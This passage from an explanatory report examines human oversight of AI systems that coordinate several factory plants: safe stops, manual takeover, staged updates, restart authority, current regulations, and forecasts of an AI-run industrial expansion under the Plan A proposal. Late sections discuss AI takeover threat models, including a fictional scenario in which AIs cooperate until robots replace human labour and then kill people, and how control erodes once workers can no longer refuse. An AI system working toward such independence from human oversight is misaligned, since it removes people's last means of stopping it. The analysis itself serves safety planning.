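| 1, housings | Leave the cutting tool stuck in the metal | Tool withdrawn, spindle still, housing clamped | 5 seconds |
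| 2, pumps | Trap water under pressure in a pump on test | Pressure released, lifted parts on the floor | 2 minutes |
| 3, hoses | Let rubber harden inside hot machinery, and stop the oven's cooling fans | Machinery empty, heaters off, fans running | 40 minutes |

Plant 3 has to shut down slowly. Its staff need electricity while they feed the remaining rubber through the machinery and let the oven cool, so cutting power to the building would prevent the plant from reaching its safe state. A fire or an injury may make a power cut unavoidable, so the company should know beforehand which machines the cut would damage and which would stay dangerous.

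A safe state must also last until help arrives. BHP's ore train stayed still for only an hour, not long enough for a crew to secure it. If Plant 3's fans have one hour of battery power and the mobile crew needs 90 minutes to get there, the plant has no safe state for a power cut at night.

Stopping one plant affects the others. A short stop at Plant 1 does little harm, because Plant 2 can keep working for two days without deliveries from it. But suppose Plant 2 stops on the morning of day 5, with its usual 120 housings in a store that holds 240. Lorries from Plant 1 still bring another 60 each night, so the store is full by the morning of day 7. The next driver has nowhere to unload and may leave the crates in front of a fire exit. The rule for stopping Plant 2 should therefore require a person to send Plant 1 a message, rather than relying only on the coordinating system.

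When one factory stops, another that shares a pipe with it has far less time to respond than one connected by lorries. If one plant produces hot liquid and the other stops accepting it, the first may have only minutes before its tank overflows. Stopping the receiving plant first, even as a precaution, could cause an accident, so the company has to work out a safe shutdown order for every such connection in advance rather than leave it to a supervisor on the night shift.

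### Taking over by hand

A stop gives people time, but someone then has to run the plants or decide to leave them idle. Sharma and Pursiainen accept greater autonomy for AI in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. For a system with several sites, taking control means more than opening a manual menu. The supervisor at the pump manufacturer would have to:

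1. Withdraw the coordinating system's permission to send instructions to any plant.
2. Delete instructions that are waiting at the site controllers.
3. Ask site staff what each machine is doing and count the stock.
4. Name one person at each plant whose instructions the site controller will accept.
5. Issue a simple plan, such as the last one that the managers approved.

If she skips step 1, the system may set Plant 1 back to 60 housings a minute after she changes it to 45. If she skips step 3, her plan will rely on the system's figures, which may be the reason she took over. The company should keep a printed plan, the phone numbers and the normal test list at each plant, since the supervisor can't rely on the system for them.

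Most published measurements of takeovers come from investigations of accidents and attacks. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's operator took control three seconds after the car alerted her that its software was disengaging, but she was in the driver's seat and knew how to drive the car. The Ukrainian power companies restored electricity by hand within six hours because crews could operate each breaker on site. Neither figure measures how long a person needs to understand and replace a plan for several factories, and none of the multi-site cases described so far includes that measurement.

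The pump manufacturer would have to measure this itself. In a drill, an assessor could give the supervisor a faulty plan and record when she notices the fault, when she decides to act, when the last plant reaches a safe state and when all three have a workable manual plan. Recording these times separately shows what to fix, since another alarm won't help much if she notices the fault after two minutes but needs three hours to find the stock figures.

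The drills should include nights, absent colleagues and two problems at once, because supervisors will respond faster in an announced drill on a quiet morning than in a real emergency. Even realistic drills are much better at finding problems than at proving that there are none. A supervisor who meets the time limit in all ten drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

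### Lost connections and conflicting orders

If a site controller receives no messages, the coordinating system may have failed, the line may be down, or there may be nothing to send. A regular signal rules out the last possibility. For example, the centre could send one every ten seconds, and a site controller could treat a minute of silence as a lost connection. The controller should then follow a rule the company has set in advance for that plant. Plant 1 could finish the day's approved work if staff are present, but go to its safe state if the building is empty.

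If every plant stops as soon as the connection fails, one fault at a telephone company can stop all production, and anyone who can cut the line can stop it deliberately. If the plants keep running, a supervisor who has just discovered a dangerous plan can't reach them. A reasonable compromise is to let plants run for a limited time after the connection fails, with a shorter limit for work that could hurt people.

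Old instructions are also a risk when the connection returns. Suppose the coordinating system tells Plant 1 at 2 a.m. to start a new batch, but the message doesn't arrive until 6 a.m., when a mechanic is working on the machine. The mechanic's lock should keep the machine from starting, but the instruction should also have an expiry time so that the site controller rejects it.

People can disagree even when every line works. The supervisor may order a stop because a customer has found cracks in the pumps, while the shift leader at Plant 2 sees a healthy line and wants to continue. The line should stop, at least until they have talked, because restarting an idle line is usually easier than recalling bad pumps. For the same reason, the shift leader can stop her own plant even if the supervisor wants it to keep running.

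This rule isn't enough at Plant 3, where the supervisor wants the plant to stop now and staff want 40 minutes to empty the machinery. The solution is to make the central command mean "go to your safe state" instead of "cut the power", and let each plant follow its own steps to get there. Staff must still be able to cut the power if they see an immediate danger.

Two people can also send conflicting instructions that don't involve stopping, such as one for 60 housings and another for 45. The site controller might then follow whichever message arrived last. To avoid this, each machine could have a switch that selects local or central control, and the supervisor's screen should show the switch's position. While a mechanic has the switch set to local, no central instruction should move the machine.

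### Updating one plant at a time

Many emergency takeovers could follow software updates, since an update can put the same new fault into every plant in one night. Like the rocket ranges, the pump manufacturer could first run a new version in shadow mode, where it would write plans from live data but not send them to the machines. Planners would compare these plans with the current version's. The manufacturer could then install the new version at one plant and later at the others.

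The rarer the fault the company wants to find, the longer it needs to wait. If a fault has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on any day, a one-week trial at one plant has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it, and a four-week trial has a 76 per cent chance. Even a long trial at Plant 3 would miss a fault in how the system links Plants 1 and 2, because Plant 3 works independently. To find that kind of fault, the company needs to simulate all three plants together and then send a small order through the real ones.

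The update also needs a *rollback*, a way to return to the previous version, which the company should practise beforehand. Rollback can restore the software in minutes, but it doesn't undo what the factory has already made. Zhu and Cai make the more general point that the consequences of physical action cannot always be reset. If the new version has milled 200 housings to the wrong size, the old version will see 200 housings in the stock records and plan to use them. Someone therefore has to check the goods and correct the records before the old version starts planning.

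Going back to an earlier software version can also reopen a security hole. The flaw that Triton exploited had a fix by June 2018, according to the FBI, but plants with older versions stayed vulnerable. A company that returned to one of those versions after a bad update would be vulnerable again. Companies should decide in advance which old versions are still acceptable. They should also update the safety layer on a separate schedule, so that a single bad update can't disable both it and the controls.

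Identical installations are easier to update, but they also help attackers. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that when third parties supply similar network set-ups to several customers, attackers who succeed at one may be able to repeat the attack at others. At least one organisation discovered altered control programs after noticing differences across several of its sites. The pump manufacturer could regularly compare the programs at the three plants with a trusted copy kept offline, because comparing the plants only with each other would miss an attack that changed all three in the same way.

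### Who may restart?

Anyone who sees a danger may stop a machine, but restarting it should be harder, because someone must first know why it stopped and whether the cause is gone. According to Kollmorgen's guide, resetting a stop must not create a hazard. Releasing the red stop button should therefore only allow a restart, and a person should have to start the machine with a separate command. Sharma and Pursiainen also require human approval before an AI system restores or reconfigures infrastructure services, because mistakes could cause major harm.

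The Triton attack shows the danger of restarting a plant without finding out why it shut down. The indictment describes two emergency shutdowns in 2017, so the plant must have restarted after the first. Dark Reading reports that the attackers installed more malicious software several weeks after the first shutdown. The safety controllers had shut the plant down as intended, but the restart gave the attackers a second chance.

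After the Starship failure, SpaceX investigated the cause under the FAA's supervision, but the FAA decided whether flights could resume. SpaceX's report listed 63 corrective actions. The FAA accepted the report and closed the investigation, but this did not permit another launch. SpaceX still had to apply for a change to its licence and provide evidence that it had carried out the actions directly tied to public safety. The arrangement wasn't fully independent, because SpaceX wrote the list that the FAA checked.

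The pump manufacturer could divide the decision in a similar way. The mechanic confirms in person that nobody is in the machine and removes his own lock. The production manager confirms that the plant is ready, and the supervisor confirms that the other plants can accept its output. If the coordinating system caused the stop, a manager who isn't judged on output should decide whether to restore the system's permission. She should restore it for one plant at first, with tight limits, while people keep planning for the other two.

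On day 7 the order is late, the customer is calling and each hour costs money, so someone will propose restarting while the investigation continues. That may be reasonable if staff can run the plant by hand and the fault was clearly in the plan, but not if the safety layer failed to act, because nobody would then know what will stop the machine next time.

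## What do laws and standards require?

No authority licenses AI systems that coordinate many sites, so the pump manufacturer could hand all three plants back to its system without asking anyone, whereas SpaceX needed a regulator's permission before Starship could fly again. Several laws and codes still affect such systems, although they were written for AI products, single machines, or groups of vehicles or reactors supervised by one team. Much of their content was not yet binding in December 2026.

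| Status in December 2026 | Rules |
|---|---|
| In force | The AI Act's duty to support staff training; the 2006 Machinery Directive; the US limit of one drone per pilot; US nuclear staffing; California's emergency rules for driverless cars |
| In effect but voluntary | The international code for autonomous ships; joint government guidance on AI in industrial control |
| Adopted, not yet applicable | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems; the new EU Machinery Regulation |
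| Proposed | The US rule for drones that fly out of sight, which reached its final review in July |

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use or because it is a safety component of a regulated product.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Its only staffing figure is for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match.

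Under Article 26, the *deployer*, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

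Competence and authority roughly match knowledge and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Neither article mentions a supervisor who has too many plants to watch, or one who loses a bonus if she stops a line. A regulator might read the word "support" as covering the first problem, but is unlikely to read it as covering the second.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. One stated reason was that the technical standards were late. A system on the market before its date generally stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The pump manufacturer could therefore install a coordinating system now and run it for years without meeting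 those duties, though regular updates would raise the question of which change counts as significant.

Until then, the manufacturer has to take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty too, by adding that companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

### Is the coordinating system high-risk?

Under the amended Act, an AI system used only for non-safety tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier of the coordinating system would probably call it a planning tool. A lawyer for an injured customer might answer that the exception applies, because the system cancelled the crack tests and a pump burst. But a safety component has to be part of something, and a planner for three plants isn't obviously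 part of any one machine.

The coordinating system is more likely to qualify as high-risk under the list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour. It scores the workers at the pump plants on their output, so it would probably be high-risk from December 2027. Oddly, this scoring would bring the system under Article 14, while the shared plan, which can do more damage, might not. The manufacturer might therefore avoid the duties by removing the scoring.

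### How the EU now treats machinery

The Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

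*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a legal commentary, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. This is true of the manufacturer's duties. The Commission has to carry over the design requirements, including Article 14, and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may never acquire the AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers for it, unless the system also has one of the uses listed in the Act. Workplace safety law would still require the factory to train its staff.

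The Machinery Regulation itself (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It introduces a rule for *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning mobile machines that can work safely in an area without an operator's constant attention, such as robot carts. According to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, such a machine must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. Annex III of the regulation sets out the rest of the rule:

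- The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and warn her of danger that requires her to intervene.
- From a distance, she may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position.
- She may do so only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working.
- If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not operate.

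The machine's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the order comes from the supervisor. This division of authority is sensible, and it resembles the separation between the remote supervisor and the safety layer at the pump plants. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, but the third condition may limit the number in practice. If 20 carts stop together, then under a strict reading, the supervisor could restart only those whose surroundings she can see.

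The rule wouldn't cover the milling machine at Plant 1, which is bolted to the floor, or the coordinating system, which has no movement or working area for anyone to see.

### A master for every autonomous ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can sail partly or wholly without a crew's intervention. The full text is in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It has been in effect since 1 July, but only as a recommendation. Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version in January 2032, according to its *MSC 111 summary report*.

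Under IMO's code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene. The master may work from an operations centre on land unless anyone is on board, in which case the master should be on board too. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* presents the master's continuous responsibility as a central feature of the code.

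The code allows only one master per ship at a time, but doesn't expressly limit how many ships one master may have. Instead, an operations centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a common plan for sharing its staff among them. The authorities of every country that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. If a centre has approval for one ship and wants to add a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

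Several provisions address the pump manufacturer's problems. A navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked that the change is correct and approved it. The master therefore reviews every revision, whereas the pump manager may approve only the first plan. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system. Only one location should have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which one.

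The code's most relevant rule for a coordinating system is that operators should treat any abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship as an alarm, its term for an alert that needs immediate attention. If the pump plants followed this rule, three simultaneous slowdowns would set off an alarm, and someone would check the screen on the first day.

In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency ends. A centre that planned for one emergency at a time would still have too few operators if a satellite fault affected five ships at once.

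### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The current American drone rules, known as Part 107, allow a remote pilot to fly only one drone at a time and normally require the pilot to keep it in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both restrictions.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The operator would appoint an *operations supervisor* responsible for overall safety. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. According to the FAA, neither would need a pilot's certificate. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* adds that an operator would have to use coordinators only "as needed", so some flights might have none.

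Under the FAA's proposed rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), one coordinator could oversee several drones, according to AirData, a drone software company. Autonomy Global (2025) lists limits on flight coordinators among the proposal's personnel rules. For lower-risk work such as parcel delivery, operators could apply for a permit, which would restrict fleet size, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Unlike a staffing ratio, a fleet cap limits how many aircraft one bad update can reach, however many people are watching.

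DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because nobody is on board to take control. This describes what operators do, but it doesn't show that a coordinator with several drones could rescue one when the technology fails.

The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but its contents were not public. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as still under review. The roles and limits could therefore differ from those proposed, and Part 107 continues to apply until a new rule takes effect.

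### Nuclear control rooms

American nuclear law has the strictest staffing ratios of the three sectors. Section 50.54(m) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules sets the minimum number of licensed staff on site during each shift. One running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. A second running reactor that shares the control room adds one operator. Three running reactors with separate control rooms need ten people.

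A licensed operator must be at the controls of each reactor while it runs, with a senior operator in the control room. These rules are written for control rooms at the plant. A company that wanted to run a reactor from another town would need an exemption or different rules.

The NRC's staffing table stops at three reactors, but NuScale designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors and one control room. After NuScale tested crews on a simulator, the NRC accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for all twelve. In 2024 the NRC proposed a similar approach for other advanced reactors, in which applicants would justify their own staffing plans. The NRC has the most detailed ratios of any regulator, yet it accepts tests as a reason to depart from them.

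### Driverless cars and industrial AI

No federal rule in the United States sets a ratio of remote staff to driverless cars or qualifications for the staff who advise the cars, so Senator Markey had to ask the companies about both in his inquiry. Car makers and operators do have to report certain crashes.

California has gone further with Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Manufacturers must give emergency services a dedicated telephone line and fit each driverless car with a device for talking to a remote human operator. Emergency officials can also tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area. The manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This duty applies to the fleet as a whole. It would have been useful in the San Francisco power cut, though a car stuck in a queue may be unable to leave.

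European rules on approving fully automated vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to carry out some tasks of an on-board operator but not to drive the vehicle, according to a French transport ministry document (DGITM, 2024). Tesla's remote staff can drive a stranded car, which would go beyond that role.

For factories and power grids, the closest official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published in December 2025. *Operational technology* means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to decide first whether they need AI for the job, to keep people responsible for important decisions, and to plan for the AI to fail safely. They also advise against letting large language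 models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and companies decide for themselves how many people they need.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Must a person be on site? | Limit on units per supervisor | Stop or takeover ability | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No | None | Overseers can reverse outputs and halt the system safely | Supplier for the design; deployer for the overseers |
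| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery (from January 2027) | No | No number; the supervisor must see the area to give a command | Remote stop, start, or move to a safe position | Manufacturer |
| IMO ship code (voluntary) | Yes, the master, if anyone is on board | No number; a staffing document for each ship | Simple, immediate override, independent of the navigation system | Master and shipping company |
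| US drones, Part 107 (in force) | Yes, within sight of the drone | One, unless the FAA waives the rule | Pilot can direct the flight | Remote pilot |
| US drones, Part 108 (proposed) | No | Several allowed, with limits; permits cap the fleet | Coordinators can intervene | Operator, through the operations supervisor |
| US nuclear plants (in force) | Yes | Minimum crew for each number of reactors | Licensed operator at the controls | Plant's licence holder |
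| Driverless cars in California (in force) | No, once the state permits driverless operation | None | Voice link to an operator; fleet told to avoid an area within two minutes | Manufacturer |
| Joint guidance on industrial AI (voluntary) | No general rule | None | Human oversight and a safe way to fail | Plant's owner or operator |

### Do the rules reach the shared plan?

If the three pump plants were in the EU in 2029, all the adopted European rules would apply. These rules would deal fairly well with a robot cart that drives towards a worker at Plant 2, because they require the manufacturer to fit the cart with protective devices and a remote stop, and the employer to assess the risk.

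The three skipped tests are a harder case. Each machine is running safely, so nobody at the plants has a reason under the Machinery Regulation to stop one. If the coordinating system counts as high-risk because it scores workers, the manufacturer must have a competent person overseeing it. But the manufacturer could appoint a different person for each plant, and Article 26 does not clearly require any of them to read all three instructions together. The law on defective products would make the manufacturer pay if a cracked pump hurt a customer, but that would happen only after the pump had left the factory.

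Almost none of these laws and standards cover the misread delivery date. Article 14 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a late order does not normally pose. This is reasonable, since a law need not protect a company from missing its own deadlines. The same kind of mistake would matter more if the pumps were for a hospital's water supply.

EU law might cover the combined plan through its concept of an *assembly of machinery*, a group of machines arranged and controlled so that they work as a whole. An assembly needs its own risk assessment, and its stop controls must also stop linked equipment if that equipment would otherwise be dangerous. HMS Networks warns that a factory that creates new hazards by adding a machine may legally become the manufacturer of the whole system. However, the Commission's guide to the older directive says that an assembly doesn't necessarily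 extend to a complete industrial plant, so three plants that exchange housings by lorry probably don't qualify. Two factories joined by a pipe would be more likely to qualify, because stopping one can endanger the other.

General workplace law applies more widely. A 1989 EU directive (89/391/EEC) makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work and requires a coherent prevention policy that covers how work is organised. An inspector could use it to ask who checks the shared plan for dangers to workers. But it doesn't protect the customer with the cracked pump, and it lets the employer choose the method.

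The ship code wouldn't fully solve the problem either. If each plant had a "master" who approved every change, three masters could still approve the three skipped tests. Ships mostly sail independently, so there is little reason for the code to require someone to check whether their voyage plans make sense together. Its alarm for abnormal situations on several ships is a start, but the skipped tests would trigger it only if somebody had classified a skipped test as abnormal.

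### The case for fixed ratios

A ratio of staff to plants is easy to enforce because an inspector can walk into an operations centre at 3 a.m., count the people and compare that with the number of plants. The inspector doesn't need access to the company's software or records, which is a considerable advantage when companies are as secretive as those that answered Senator Markey.

A required staffing ratio also makes it harder to cut staff gradually. Months without an accident make extra staff look wasteful, even if they prevented one. Uber was able to remove the second operator from its test cars before the Tempe crash because no rule required two.

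But no single limit on how many machines one person may supervise would suit every kind of work. US law requires four licensed people for one ordinary reactor, while each Waymo agent served dozens of cars. Even within one factory, the right limit changes with the software, the alarms and how often the machines need help. If the law set the limit too low, companies would lose the benefit of better automation, and supervisors with almost nothing to do might stop paying attention. If it set the limit too high, companies could use the law to defend themselves after an accident.

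### The case for performance tests

A performance test measures whether people can do the job. Suppose a network fault hits all three pump plants, and each must receive the right command within ten minutes. In drills, the supervisor needs four minutes per plant. She finishes the second plant after 8 minutes and the third after 12, so she passes with two plants and fails with three. The company could hire a second supervisor, or let her send one command to all three plants and test her again. Only the first change would help the company meet a required ratio of supervisors to plants.

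Tests have weaknesses that ratios don't. A company can rehearse for an announced drill, choose its best supervisor or leave out the hardest faults. A perfect score in a handful of drills proves little, and the result may no longer hold after the next software update. A regulator also needs staff who can design a good test, which is difficult for an agency that is losing experienced people.

It is probably better to use tests to set a minimum number of operators and then enforce it, as with NuScale's six operators. The ship code does something similar with its staffing documents. Under that code, staffing may be reviewed when a centre adds a second ship, and a similar change elsewhere should prompt a new test. For factories, an outside examiner should choose which faults to test and on which night. A new plant, a major update or a cut in staff should require another test.

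Supervisor ratios and drills can both miss a fault in the plan. If the pump manufacturer assigned a supervisor to each of the three plants, it would satisfy a one-to-one ratio, but all three supervisors could watch their plants meet the wrong targets. A drill would reveal this problem only if the examiner put the fault in the plan instead of in a machine.

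## What oversight is proposed if AI comes to run whole industries?

Legislators wrote today's rules for factories where people still do much of the work. Some researchers expect AI and robots to take over most of it, and a few have proposed how governments could supervise the result. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) forecast that production could grow in a feedback loop as robot factories build more and better robot factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and written as a story, recommends international limits on that kind of growth in a proposal called Plan A. No government has adopted the plan.

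Davidson and Hadshar's forecast has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Each worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI can follow the work and give advice from moment to moment. The AI could also adjust the plans of many people on a complicated project. This stage resembles the pump manufacturer's coordinating system on a much larger scale. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, *nanotechnology*, atom-scale machines build almost any structure, and faster than large machines can. Davidson and Hadshar put AI-directed labour first because it needs better software but not better robots. They add that people could choose to stop before any of these stages.

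### How AI direction might raise output tenfold

For the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar multiply three estimates:

better workers × better-run firms × more manual workers = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Davidson and Hadshar round the product of three factors to about 10. The first is extrapolated from studies of how much workers' output varies, and it puts a worker who outperforms about 999 in every 1,000 colleagues at 1.6 to 1.9 times the average output. The second assumes that AI could raise ordinary firms to the level of top ones, which produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much with the same resources, depending on the study. The third assumes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI move to manual work, but they cite no data for it. With the lowest of these figures and no new manual workers, output would rise to only about 2.7 times its current level (1.6 × 1.7).

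The first two factors probably also overlap, since a firm can be highly productive partly because it has good workers. The number of machines also limits output. Suppose the milling machine at Plant 1 cuts metal for 12 hours a day and spends the rest waiting for tools, material or people. Perfect direction could at most double its output, and assigning a former accountant to it would add nothing. The manufacturer would need more machines, which take time to make.

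People may not cooperate either. Davidson and Hadshar accept that the speed of this stage depends on human adaptability and regulation, and that workers might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the gains. Lee and colleagues' interviews suggest that some workers would quietly go back to their own methods. The tenfold figure is therefore more an optimistic guess at what is possible than a forecast of what factories will do.

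### How quickly robots could multiply

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that if AI controlled the robots, their number could double in about one year at first. One of their two methods starts with an American manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

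The paper then adjusts this figure for construction time. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and building it in weeks would be extremely expensive if it were possible at all. This raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour for planning and design brings it back to a year or less. However, one passage in the appendix inconsistently concludes that doubling would take "a few years". After six years, a one-year doubling time gives 64 times as many robots, while a three-year doubling time gives 4 times as many.

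The robots' reliability matters just as much. If repairs and charging kept each robot idle two-thirds of the time, it would earn $80,000 a year and need 15 months to pay for itself, before any allowance for new factories. Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, similarly argues that Plan A's economic model moves too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that are "reliable, legally deployable, organisationally integrated". The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he doesn't address its detailed arguments for rapid change. That may be a fair complaint, but arguments don't show that the robots will work. In the laboratory set-up described earlier, twelve robots still needed two people.

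Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as it would if robot costs fell at the same rate as costs in the whole economy. Nine doublings would then take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years and multiply the number of robots by 512. They suggest doublings in days or weeks as an upper limit, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is weak, since flies find their food ready-made and robots need refined metal and chips. In reply to worries about materials, they say that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes. However, people had decades to find those substitutes and might have only a year if robots multiplied this fast.

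### When the AI no longer needs workers

Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring one sooner. An AI that exists only in data centres needs people to run the power stations, replace broken chips and build the next data centre. In the first stage, those people take its orders but can refuse them. If enough drivers, electricians and machine operators stayed at home, production would stop within days, but a strike would have no effect once robots do their jobs.

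In AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China let AIs build factories in special economic zones with few regulations. Car plants switch to making robots, and production reaches about a million a month. In one of the two endings, the AIs cooperate with people until the robot economy can run without human help, then kill them in 2030. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of what an AI would want, but it explains why the AI Futures Project cares about factories as well as software.

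Refusing to work is a weak control even today. Workers may see no reason to refuse, as with the three skipped tests at the pump plants. A general strike would be useful only once everyone knew the system was dangerous. But that is also when other controls are most likely to have failed, so if AI replaced these workers, people would lose a last resort. They could keep some of this protection by reserving a few essential jobs for themselves, such as renewing the system's permissions or turning the physical key on a safety controller. Companies would face constant pressure to automate those jobs too, since each one slows production.

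### Monitored zones in Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together, make all AI research public, and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040. It says it is recommending this agreement, not predicting it, though the effects that follow in the group's story are predictions.

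Plan A also uses special economic zones, but for the opposite purpose. The participating countries would confine "AI-enabled industry" to them so that everyone could watch it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains the reasoning in his essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise by a factor of (2.5 / 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years, and America could crush its rival. Either country might therefore start an arms race to avoid falling behind. Somebody could also misuse the new technology, for instance to make biological weapons.

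All the parties would monitor the zones much as they would monitor data centres. For data centres, each side would send auditors to the other's sites and to the factories that make AI chips. Monitoring equipment, including network taps, would show both sides what the computers are doing. AIs from other companies and countries would also watch the AIs at work and report anything suspicious to people. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the rules for chips would include registration, inspections and a public database, and either country could halt the computing remotely.

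Factories would be harder to monitor than data centres. Alexander reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, partly because a few factories make them all and keep customer records. Robots would be harder to trace because their motors, bearings and metal parts come from thousands of suppliers. A zone would offset some of this difficulty, because inspectors could use the same independent checks on goods and electricity as a supervisor at the pump plants.

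The pump manufacturer has plants in three towns. If its coordinating system made it "AI-enabled", it would have to move the plants into a zone or give up the system. Foreign inspectors inside the zone might also read its production plans, which most companies consider secret.

### Permits for 80 million robots

Plan A would limit the number of robots through cap-and-trade. Governments would set a maximum, each robot would need a permit, and companies could trade permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review that endorses much of the plan, quotes the scenario's figures for the United States in 2032, when the cap is 80 million robots and demand is so high that a permit costs about $200,000. If the cap counts robots in use, it allows about one for every four Americans.

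The reviewer thinks $200,000 is too low a price for a lasting permit, and Davidson and Hadshar's figures suggest why. A robot that costs $100,000 and earns $240,000 a year would pay for itself and the permit in 15 months, so companies would bid up the permit price. A robot that earned only an ordinary worker's $40,000 a year would take seven and a half years. The price therefore depends on uncertain assumptions about what robots can do. If robots are unreliable, few companies will want permits and the cap will have little effect.

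Permits could also become a major source of public money. If the government sold all 80 million at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. The review mentions a "citizen's dividend", a payment to everyone, of $45,000 in 2032, while *Introducing Plan A* starts it at $25,000 in 2033. With either figure, a government that used permit revenue to fund household incomes might hesitate to suspend permits after a breach.

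Accounts also differ on how much growth the plan allows. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the limit at one doubling a year in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The scenario text quoted in the review allows robot and computing production to grow fourfold each year, which is two doublings.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | Limit on robot and computing production | Scenario text, quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* |
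| Twofold a year | Limit on growth | Rodriguez and Cox |
| 80 to 85 per cent a year | Growth in output from about 2033 | *Plan A by AI 2040*; Rodriguez and Cox |
| 200-fold over the 2030s | World output | Scenario footnote, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post |

The last three figures are consistent. Growing 200-fold in ten years means about 70 per cent a year on average, and 85 per cent is just short of a doubling. The twofold limit therefore probably applies to the whole economy and the fourfold limit to robots and chips. Both limits can hold at first, while robots do only a small share of the work, but not for long if companies use their full allowance. After three years of fourfold growth there would be 64 times as many robots, while the economy would be only about 6 times as large.

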